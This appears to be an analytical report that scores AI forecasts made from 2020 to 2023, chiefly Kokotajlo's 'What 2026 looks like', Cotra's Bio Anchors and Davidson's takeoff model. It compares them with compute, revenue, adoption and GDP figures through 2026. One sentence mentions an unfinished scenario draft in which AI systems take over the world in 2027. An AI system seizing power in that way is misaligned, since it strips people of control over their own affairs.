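Cotra's model predicts the year in which somebody could afford a transformative training run, and Finnveden's curves predict test scores, but neither predicts how many people would be using AI in 2025 or what they would pay for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group, the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to predict these things in *What 2026 looks like*, which he wrote in August 2021 for a workshop on detailed stories about the future. He described 2022 as plausibly as he could, then described 2023 assuming his account of 2022 was true, and continued in the same way to 2026. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, so scoring it claim by claim is a little harsh. But many of the claims are specific enough to check, and only some of them depend on compute.

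### Claims that rest on compute

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo told *Asterisk* magazine that he had looked at Cotra's work and extended the growth in model size. For 2025, he started from Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices and algorithmic progress and made both trends about 50% faster. The table gives signed errors in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

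| Year | Claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Largest models about the size of GPT-3 | PaLM had three times as many parameters | +0.5 |
| 2023 | Largest models have about half a trillion parameters | PaLM was already that size in 2022 | Unclear, since OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size |
| 2023 | Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars | GPT-4 cost about $100 million | −0.3 or lower |
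| 2024 | Largest run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4.5 took more than 10²⁶ | At least +0.3 |
| 2025 | Training takes ten times less compute than in 2020 | About 200 times less | +1.3 |
| 2025 | Compute is ten times cheaper than in 2020 | Four to nine times cheaper | −0.36 to −0.05 |

The last two outcomes use Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for language models and Cotra's 2020 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Kokotajlo concluded that a model costing $1 billion to train in 2020 would cost $10 million in 2025. The actual cost was closer to $1 million because algorithms improved far more than he assumed, although chips improved slightly less. He had deliberately been more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms but still underestimated their improvement by more than a factor of ten.

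He also thought developers would be a bit less willing to spend than Cotra did. That was right in a narrow sense, since the largest run of 2025 probably cost somewhat less than her $1 billion. But he predicted that models would become so expensive in 2023 that nobody would train a substantially bigger one in 2024. Cotra's implied growth rate gives about 10²⁶ FLOP for 2024, twice his figure and closer to GPT-4.5's total. His numbers also do not fit together well. In his forecast, the largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet models have "trillions" by 2025.

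### Claims about products and customers

The other claims concern what developers would build and who would buy it.

| Year | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Developers tune models into chatbots that people pay for because they are fun | OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within a year or so | OpenAI was earning more than $2 billion a year by December |
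| 2024 | Hype fades, and new factories ease the chip shortage | Neither happened |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models spread from late 2024, but developers kept building bigger ones too |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Cicero, a program from Meta, played at a strong human level in 2022 |
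| 2026 | Assistants do serious paid work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Both happened |
| 2026 | AI products have not sped up world economic growth | Apparently right so far, judging by American figures |

The claim about models running longer is the most impressive, and it relied little on compute projections. Kokotajlo told Collier that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can be tuned to write it, a model that writes can make notes to itself while working out an answer, and several such models can check one another's work. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks. He thought he had been somewhat lucky to get the years right.

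Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI assistants would arrive but was wrong about how developers would build them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, then turn them into assistants that could also play video games with their owners. Developers instead built practice problems in mathematics, programming and web research. The result achieved by Cicero, a Diplomacy program, was also weaker than it looks. As Kokotajlo remembers it, the program matched people only while they did not know they were playing against a machine.

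The 2023 revenue claim holds for GPT-4's final training run, since $2 billion is about twenty times what that run cost. The business could still have lost money, because it also had to pay for research, failed experiments and answering users' questions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2026 on $10 billion of revenue, so it spent about two dollars for each dollar it took in.

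Kokotajlo concedes that he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He also expected AI-written propaganda to be so effective by 2026 that the internet would split into separate ideological territories. He told Collier he had probably been wrong about this, though nobody outside the companies and bot farms can measure it well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the propaganda prediction as a miss, along with two events that came sooner than he expected. These were Cicero and the American restrictions on chip exports to China, which he had predicted for 2024 but which began in late 2022.

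### The 2025 grading

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is the most systematic evaluation so far. The grader picked out every statement about 2022 to 2024 that could count as a meaningful prediction and scored each from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on) for difficulty.

| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
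| Totally correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Totally wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column is the sum of the yearly figures. The published totals, 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, leave out two predictions. Either way, a little over half were fully correct. The share falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, and five of the seven wrong predictions were for 2024. The grader expected predictions to be less accurate the further ahead they were made, which would also apply to those for 2025 and 2026.

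These scores are one person's judgement after about an hour's work, mostly from intuition with an occasional web search. Eli Lifland looked at the first version and the grader changed several scores, but Lifland did not review every prediction. The counts also give "The hype is building" the same weight as a figure for the largest training run. Multiplying correctness by difficulty partly corrects for this, and Kokotajlo's average on that measure was 3.37. Researchers at the consultancy Arb had earlier given the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov 2.50 on the same measure, but Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison favours Kokotajlo. A better comparison would be with other detailed scenarios from 2021, and Kokotajlo invited critics to produce one that had done better.

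The grader named three of Kokotajlo's predictions as the most impressive: the one about revenue in 2023, the one that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024, and the figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second and third look weaker now. A commenter pointed out that xAI had trained Grok-2 in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes the figure seem almost exact. But Kokotajlo's claim covered every training run, and OpenAI presumably did much of the work on GPT-4.5 that year, using at least twice his figure and about five times GPT-4's total. The grading appeared in February 2025, just as such models were coming out. In 2026, Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that developers had trained bigger models in 2024.

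The grader judged Kokotajlo's specific technical claims more accurate than his claims about society, and thought he was if anything too cautious about capabilities. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, has so far predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario dates from 2025, so it falls outside the period this report covers, but its results are a reason not to assume that his earlier accuracy will continue.

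The published story also ends in 2026, before its most demanding predictions. When Kokotajlo wrote it, his median date for human-level AI was around 2029, and in an unfinished draft for 2027 AI systems took over the world. He later complained that readers who expected human-level AI to take another twenty years had found the story about right without noticing where it was heading. Good marks for 2022 to 2026 mean that the story was roughly right about those five years, but they are weak evidence about 2027.

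### Growth and revenue in late 2026

Transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as before, which means 20% or 30% a year for a country that usually grows by 2% or 3%. Growth in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is far below that. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts annualised quarterly growth of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. The 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026 was the fastest in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), so the economy had grown that fast in 2023, when few businesses used AI for much.

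AI appears in the 2026 GDP figures mainly as construction and equipment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later does useful work with it, so this investment is poor evidence about the claim in Kokotajlo's story, which concerned the effect of AI products.

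AI investment adds to American GDP through the part that Americans build themselves. An imported server has roughly no net effect, because statisticians count it under investment and then subtract it as an import. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter, and the newspaper misread this as evidence that AI spending was holding the economy back. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had predicted early in the year that AI investment would add 0.4 points to growth.

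An effect of that size is hard to detect in growth statistics. The first official estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%, and a month later statisticians raised it by 0.9 points, more than twice Oxford Economics' figure. The statistics are precise enough to show that AI has not yet been transformative in Cotra's sense, but not to show whether it adds half a point to growth or nothing.

The developers' revenue is a clearer measure. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* puts the figure a year earlier at $1.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI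 Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while for some of those sales OpenAI counts only its own share (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026), so the sum of the two companies' revenue is only a rough guide.

Together they earned about $27 billion in the quarter, up from roughly $5 billion a year earlier. The increase, about $22 billion a quarter or $89 billion a year, equals 0.4% of 2021 US GDP. Even if all of it were new output produced in the United States, it would have added less than half a percentage point to growth, so revenue could grow this fast while GDP growth stayed ordinary. The actual contribution was smaller because some of the customers are abroad and some of the money would otherwise have been spent on other software or on staff.

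Adoption has grown more slowly than revenue. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that rate, AI would take more than four years to reach half of all firms. Much of the growth in revenue must therefore come from existing customers using more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), on the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers had raised their spending roughly ninefold.

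Finished products have not increased as fast as AI use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) finds that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue are rolling out AI agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

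### Why use lags behind scores

A compute forecast estimates FLOP from spending and capability from FLOP. It omits the steps between capability and economic effect, and three of these explain most of the gap between predictions and outcomes.

One is reliability. METR's headline time horizons are for tasks that a model completes half the time, and an employer needs to know which half. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours, and checking a model's attempt takes 4. If the attempt fails, the person does the job from scratch. The expected time is 4 + (1 − p) × 16 hours, where p is the chance of success:

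| Chance of success | Expected hours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | None |
| 50% | 12 | 25% |
| 90% | 5.6 | 65% |
| 100% | 4 | 75% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A model that improves from never succeeding to succeeding a quarter of the time has made striking progress on a benchmark without saving anyone time. If checking still takes a quarter as long as doing the task, even a perfect model can save at most three quarters of the time. In 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that developers in 2024 would easily get a system to do impressive things but, for most tasks, would not get it to perform acceptably every time.

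The coding study points to a related limit, which is that only part of a job gets faster. Suppose coding was a share s of the work, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. A release then takes 1 − s + s ÷ 2.8 of its former time, and releases would rise by 30% if s were about 36%. This would be enough to explain the study's two numbers, provided more activity means faster work. Some of the extra code may instead have been unnecessary, which would also fit the flat downloads.

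Having enough money for one training run does not guarantee enough compute to run the model for everyone who could use it. On Cotra's central assumption, a brain-sized model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of humanlike thought. At the H100's price-performance and 40% of its top speed, each copy would occupy about $1.1 million of chips, and an hour of thought would cost about $40, which is in the range of what American professionals earn. The $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend on AI hardware would pay for about 200,000 copies. Running day and night, they would do the thinking of about 900,000 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. That is about as many people as one or several large companies employ, and the effect would be much smaller than an industrial revolution. Today's models are far smaller and cheaper to run than Cotra's hypothetical one, but they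 cannot do as much.

Kokotajlo ran into this limit with his video-game companion. He told Collier he had not considered that a model would have to process a constant stream of images to play along, which is expensive, for a feature that would bring in little money. He said he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. The idea would have seemed plausible based on capability alone, since programs could already play many such games.

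Adoption takes time even when a tool is reliable and cheap. A company has to connect it to its records, decide who answers for mistakes and reorganise the work around it. The Census and McKinsey figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because firms would also hold back if the tools were not yet worth buying. Collier suggested more broadly that people with bullish views of AI underestimate how slowly things happen in the physical world. Kokotajlo used to believe this but now calls it a myth. He said he had been wrong about chip factories but had otherwise slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He had written of hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots by 2026, and ChatGPT alone now has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI figures reported in ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026).

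He also counted his GDP prediction among the underestimates, but the American data do not support that, and he may have judged himself too harshly. His answer fits the number of users better than the growth figures.

### The case that the effects are arriving fast

Someone who expects the economic effects soon can accept all the figures above and point to how fast they are changing. Two companies' revenue of $27 billion a quarter is about $108 billion a year. If it tripled every year, it would reach $2.9 trillion in three years, or 13% of American GDP in 2021, and the increase in the third year alone would exceed 8% of GDP. On this view, growth statistics look ordinary in 2026 because AI revenue, like anything that grows exponentially, looks negligible until shortly before it dominates.

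Tripling is also slower than Anthropic's recent growth. Growth of 47% a quarter, though down sharply from 144% the quarter before, would still multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year. The company's annualised revenue, based on its latest month or so of sales, rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October alone. Revenue also misses some of the value people get from AI. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, and GDP largely misses the value the rest get for free.

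Kokotajlo makes a more general argument for taking fast growth seriously. He thinks economists who rule out growth above 10% a year are treating recent growth rates as a law, even though growth was once far slower than it is now, and plants and animals show that complex things can multiply within weeks. The same reasoning two hundred years ago would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that no industrial revolution was about to happen. Both are right, so the question has to be settled with evidence about AI in particular.

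Annual revenue figures can hide a stall within the year. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and that its performance in the quarter was almost 20% below internal projections. *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (Eastmoney, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes this to a lukewarm reception for the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. Customers may simply have moved to a competitor, and Anthropic was still growing quickly in October.

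The bigger weakness of the fast reading is that revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain. In the short run, companies can buy AI with experimental budgets or for fear of falling behind. Such budgets could not cover spending on the scale of 13% of GDP, so customers would have to earn it back through higher output or lower costs. There is no sign yet that more of them are doing so, since the share of firms reporting higher profits has stayed flat at 37% in McKinsey's data. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If it gets there while the share of firms reporting higher profits stays flat, revenue will be a poor measure of AI's economic effect.

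## Which link caused the error in Bio Anchors

Cotra gave a number for every step from a company's budget to a date, so other people can work out which one caused the error. Nobody knows yet whether transformative AI will arrive before or after her median of about 2050, but opinion has shifted to much earlier dates. In his 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the range of current forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail. He concludes that she got almost everything right except algorithmic progress, and that this one bad estimate ruined the forecast.

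He is right about the years up to 2025, but the date also depends on the assumptions that spending would grow more slowly after 2025 and that algorithms could improve only up to a limit.

### Yearly growth, forecast and observed

Alexander's figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared a successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data. Each figure in the first two columns is the factor by which an input grows in a year. The other two columns are calculated from these.

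| Input | Cotra | Observed, 2020–2025 | Gap per year, OOMs | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.08 | 13% |
| Price-performance | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Length of training runs | Not modelled | 1.5 | 0.18 | 27% |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | 0.66 | 100% |

For algorithms the gap is log₁₀(3.0 ÷ 1.3), or 0.36 OOM a year, a little over half of the total. Leaving out run length amounts to forecasting that it would not grow. (The rows add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.)

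Alexander mistakenly writes that Cotra and Davidson, who wrote the successor model, expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year. That figure is the observed growth in physical compute, 1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5. The forecast factors multiply to 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.4. The mistake makes the forecast look better than it was. Over ten years, the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to 4.7 orders of magnitude, while the true gap, between 2.4 and 10.7, compounds to 6.6.

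Cotra's figure for spending growth looks close for a single year, but the difference between 1.4x and 1.7x a year compounds to a factor of about 340 over 30 years.

The 55% algorithmic share depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, the least certain number in the table. Ho and colleagues' 2024 interval for that rate in language models runs from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The algorithmic share falls to 33% at the low end, making run length the largest item, and rises to 68% at the high end.

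### From growth rates to dates

Alexander describes the distance Cotra's model had to cover as twelve OOMs, from about 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 to about 10³⁵ for human-level AI. At a constant rate, the time needed is 12 divided by the yearly growth in OOMs:

- at 2.4 times a year, 12 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 32 years, which gives 2052
- at 10.7 times a year, 12 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12 years, which gives 2032

The first result matches Cotra's calculated median of 2052. The mistaken 3.6 would give about 2042. The match is partly luck, because her actual model had a distribution of thresholds, growth rates that changed over time, and limits on spending and algorithms. The simplified version still shows how much each correction changes the date.

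| Inputs corrected | OOMs per year | Years to cover 12 OOMs | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 32 | 2052 |
| Price-performance | 0.41 | 30 | 2050 |
| Spending | 0.46 | 26 | 2046 |
| Run length | 0.55 | 22 | 2042 |
| All except algorithms | 0.67 | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms | 0.74 | 16 | 2036 |
| All | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithms alone removes 16 of the 20 years between 2052 and 2032. Correcting the other three removes 14. These add up to more than 20 because faster growth in one input leaves less time for the others to matter. Correcting algorithms after the other three removes only six years. Algorithms therefore account for between 31% and 77% of the error in the date, depending on the order of the corrections. The 55% is a share of the error in growth rates and does not apply to the error in years.

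The 2032 date also assumes that every observed rate continues, but run length can't keep growing at its observed rate. If run length started at 100 days and grew 1.5 times a year, it would exceed three years after six years, and a run's chips would be out of date before it finished. But if run length had stopped growing in 2025, the date would move only to 2033.

### Growth before and after 2025

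The table of growth factors compares different periods. Cotra's 1.4 for spending is the yearly growth she assumed after 2025, when she expected spending to double every two years. The observed 1.7 covers the five years up to 2025, for which she forecast a much steeper rise, to $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025. Her forecasts for those five years imply that physical compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, slightly faster than the 3.6 that Alexander reports.

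A like-for-like comparison completely changes how the error is divided among the links. The figures below are total growth from 2020 to 2025, in OOMs. The lower figure for observed physical compute uses Alexander's rate, and the higher one uses the estimate of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3.

| | Cotra | Observed | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.1 | 2.8 to 3.1 | −0.3 to 0 |
| Algorithms | 0.6 | 2.4 | +1.8 |
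| Effective compute | 3.7 | 5.2 to 5.5 | +1.5 to +1.8 |

On these figures, algorithms account for the whole error up to 2025, and physical compute either adds nothing to it or slightly offsets it. This supports Alexander's verdict more strongly for this period than his own table does.

Run length also needs moving to another row, because Cotra's model counts it as spending. Combining the two rows gives observed growth of about 2.6 times a year against her 1.4, and spending's share of the gap rises to 40%. That 40% is the price of assuming a slowdown after 2025, if the slowdown does not happen. To see what it does to the date, the twelve-OOM calculation can use her own forecast of physical compute up to 2025 and then vary what comes later:

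| Algorithms | Physical compute after 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 1.3 times a year | Cotra's 1.8 times a year | 2047 |
| Cotra's 1.3 | Observed 3.6 | 2037 |
| Observed 3.0 | Cotra's 1.8 | 2034 |
| Observed 3.0 | Observed 3.6 | 2031 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithms still moves the forecast the most, by 13 years, but correcting the assumed slowdown moves it by ten on its own. It is much too early to call the slowdown a mistake, however. Growth after 2025 has so far been faster than Cotra assumed, but there is barely a year of data, and companies may yet run short of money or power. Her error on algorithms is better established, with five years of evidence.

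Cotra's caps on algorithmic improvement matter just as much. For the medium-horizon anchor, the one nearest her median, she capped the total gain after 2020 at 3 OOMs. At a 3.0-fold gain per year, algorithms would have reached that cap in 2026. The other 9 OOMs would have to come from physical compute, which on her assumptions takes until about 2048. The faster rate doesn't bring the date forward, because at her original rate algorithms would also have gained about 3 OOMs by then.

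Changing only the halving time in Cotra's 2020 spreadsheet would hardly have moved her central date. It would have raised the chance of transformative AI in the few years after 2020, because the anchors that require less compute would have come within reach sooner. Hadshar also found that lengthening the halving time by 70% made almost no difference with the tournament's inputs. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, but this is true only if the correction removes the cap on that progress as well as raising its rate.

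### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, released *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in January 2023, just after this report's cutoff. He kept her premise that AI capability rises with effective compute and added feedback loops. In his model, AI that can do some useful work attracts investment in larger training runs and speeds up research on chips and algorithms.

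According to Alexander's 2023 review on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from AI that could do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His estimates ranged from 1 to 9 orders of magnitude, with the most probability around 4. He then used a standard economic formula for how far machines can replace workers when some tasks still need people, and ran many simulations with different values for 16 main parameters and about 50 others. In the median scenario, human-level AI arrived in 2043. The simulated move from 20% to 100% of human work took about three years.

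Crox started from the interactive version of Davidson's model, which put the arrival of AI that could automate the whole economy in 2040. He replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's, so that effective compute grew about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. He also lowered the training compute needed for full automation. He guessed that the best models of 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he estimated that training them took about 10²⁷ FLOP in terms of 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of the 10³⁶ Davidson had used.

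| Changes to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios. He assumed that growth would slow after 2025 in the central and conservative scenarios and continue at its current pace in the aggressive one. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, in about 2035 in the conservative one, and by the end of 2026 in the aggressive one, which is now almost certainly wrong.

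Alexander's summary is that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. With those numbers alone, the model gave late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 came from the lower threshold, which Crox called the more debatable change. When he made each change separately, the threshold moved the date more than the growth rates did. The re-run is therefore weaker support for blaming algorithms than Alexander's summary suggests, especially since Crox's new growth rates also raised physical compute.

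Crox's threshold rests mainly on the guess of 2.5%. He found that figure hard to support with data and pointed to METR's tests, in which models of late 2024 matched what human researchers did in about four hours. His conservative scenario assumed 1% and a distance of eight OOMs, which puts the threshold back at 10³⁵. Still, his approach has an advantage over brain comparisons because it extrapolates from how much useful work existing models do, so the estimate can be corrected as models improve.

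Davidson's model also had a spending error much like Cotra's. He assumed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034 and that spending would surge only after that. When Alexander reviewed the model a few months after its release, he already thought this was far too late.

### Critics who saw the weak inputs

Nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, argued in 2022 that Cotra's report mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades. He tested this by changing how far prices fell. The estimated chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% with her full projection, 52% with an improvement of about 900-fold, and still 34% with no hardware improvement.

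These results are what a broad distribution should produce. Cotra's thresholds span some 20 OOMs and her full projection of hardware prices covers about seven, so each OOM of cheaper hardware adds about six percentage points. The criticism also concerns 2100, and cheaper hardware matters a great deal for whether AI arrives this century but much less for whether it arrives by 2035. Price-performance also turned out to be the input with the smallest gap.

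Nostalgebraist came closer to identifying the error in an aside. He noted that the remaining 34% depended on Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, the part she had spent the least time on, and he thought she had put her effort into the wrong parts of the model. Alexander had never been persuaded by the main argument, but he grants that the forecast failed on algorithmic progress.

Marius Hobbhahn went further and changed the numbers. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) he kept Cotra's structure and replaced the inputs he disagreed with:

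| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Doubling time of price-performance | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Compute to run the model, against the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10 times as much | About a third |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Median date | About 2052 | About 2036 |

Hobbhahn thought that progress was faster for language models than for image models, and that the usual measurements missed gains from better software for running the chips and from AI tools that help researchers. But his doubling times amount to growth of only 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, which closes between a fifth and a third of the gap to the observed 3.0. By the constant-rate arithmetic, his growth rates alone would bring the date forward from 2052 to about 2046. The lower compute requirement would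 bring it to about 2043, and the rest of the shift must come mainly from the weights. Hobbhahn identified the right weakness, but most of his shorter timeline came from changes to the threshold, which nobody has been able to check.

One of his more extreme possibilities has nearly been tested. In an aggressive version of his model, he gave about a 15% chance that existing designs would be enough for transformative AI with 10 times more compute and some engineering. GPT-4 used roughly 10 times as much compute as PaLM, and Grok 3 used about 100 times as much. He allowed up to four years for such a model to change the economy, and that period is nearly over for GPT-4.

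Hobbhahn's later revisions are mixed too. By December 2023, he had accepted that he was wrong about hardware progress, which is faster when one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers use. He had also moved his median to 2030 or earlier. He gave substantial probability to AI that could automate most jobs arriving before 2026, but it did not.

### What wider inputs would have changed

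Hobbhahn had also objected to Cotra's use of single fixed growth rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection and adds that allowing for uncertainty in those rates would make the final distribution much wider, perhaps so wide that it would do little to narrow anyone's beliefs about when AI will arrive.

A wider distribution over growth would have raised the chance of an early arrival, because the model could then have reached the middle thresholds early, not just the low ones. It would not have corrected the median. If a forecaster thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below 2.4 times a year, half the probability still falls on dates after 2052.

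Suppose that Cotra had given a 20% chance to growth of 10.7 times a year and kept 80% on her own rates. By 2031, the faster rate takes effective compute to about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, past the medians of four anchors that together have 65% of the weight. Her original model gave about a 10% chance by 2031, according to *Biological Anchors*. Counting an anchor as affordable once compute passes its median, the combined chance is roughly:

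0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 65% = 21%

This figure is crude and ignores the caps. But it doubles the probability of the outcome that many forecasters now consider likely, and no one would have needed to predict in 2020 that algorithms would improve threefold a year.

Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input and measures the effect on the result, would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. That would have required a wide enough range, because the effect would have looked small if Cotra had varied the rate only between her own slowest and fastest values, 1.2 and 1.4 times a year. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown, already supported a wider range. It found that the compute needed for translation halved every six months, or fell fourfold a year. She would also have had to vary the caps.

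### Checking a corrected model against opinion

Alexander reports that the corrected model's date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because people who expect AI soon have seen the same growth in compute, and some of them built their views on similar models. In his 2023 review, Alexander himself suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs, without bad intent, until the answer sounds sensible. At that time, the 2030s or early 2040s sounded sensible, and Davidson's 2043 roughly fit that too.

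A commenter on Astral Codex Ten applied this suspicion to the error in Bio Anchors, suggesting that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else and still arrived at a respectable date. In that case, social pressure would have determined the total, and blaming one parameter would be a mistake. Alexander replied that she had little room to adjust, because only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed and her other inputs were about right. Even rounding that study's rate up instead of down would have left her forecast far too late.

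The commenter answered that her 2022 update had found about five other ways to shorten the timeline, none of them a simple increase in the algorithmic rate. This shows that she had room to change the forecast by adjusting the model's inputs. She also raised the lifetime anchor's median tenfold, partly because the lower figure implied that existing systems might already be transformative. That was a sensible use of evidence, but it also meant changing an input because of the result. None of this shows that she steered the forecast towards 2050. As the commenter admitted, the suspicion is nearly impossible to test, and it applies equally to anyone who now corrects her model and gets 2030.

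Corrected versions of the model also show that its forecast depends heavily on the inputs. Cotra's inputs give about 2050, Hobbhahn's give 2036, and the superforecasters' inputs from the 2022 tournament give about 2090. With dates this far apart, neither one forecaster's miss nor one corrected set of inputs shows whether the method works. Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still defended the method, which is consistent if its purpose is to set rough limits. A fair test would need many forecasters to publish their full sets of inputs in advance, so that the resulting forecasts could be scored against an arrival date.

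The arrival date would also test the threshold, which the division of the error leaves out. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year from GPT-3's level, each possible date implies a different requirement:

| Transformative AI arrives | Effective compute by then, FLOP | Against Cotra's medium-horizon median, OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 × 10³¹ | −2.8 |
| 2030 | 6 × 10³³ | −0.7 |
| 2032 | 7 × 10³⁵ | +1.4 |
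| 2035 | 8 × 10³⁸ | +4.4 |
| 2040 | 10⁴⁴ | +9.6 |

If transformative AI arrives around 2030 or 2031, Cotra's central threshold was about right and her growth rates caused nearly all of the error. If it arrives in 2028, her threshold was too high and her growth rates were too low, and both made her forecast too late. If it arrives in 2040 and growth continues at its current rate until then, the implied requirement would be higher than her figure for all of animal evolution, so an arrival that late would more likely mean that growth had slowed or that effective compute was the wrong thing to measure. Her original date of 2050 could still prove right, but at her medium-horizon threshold, growth in effective compute would have to fall now from a factor of 10.7 a year to an average of about 1.6.
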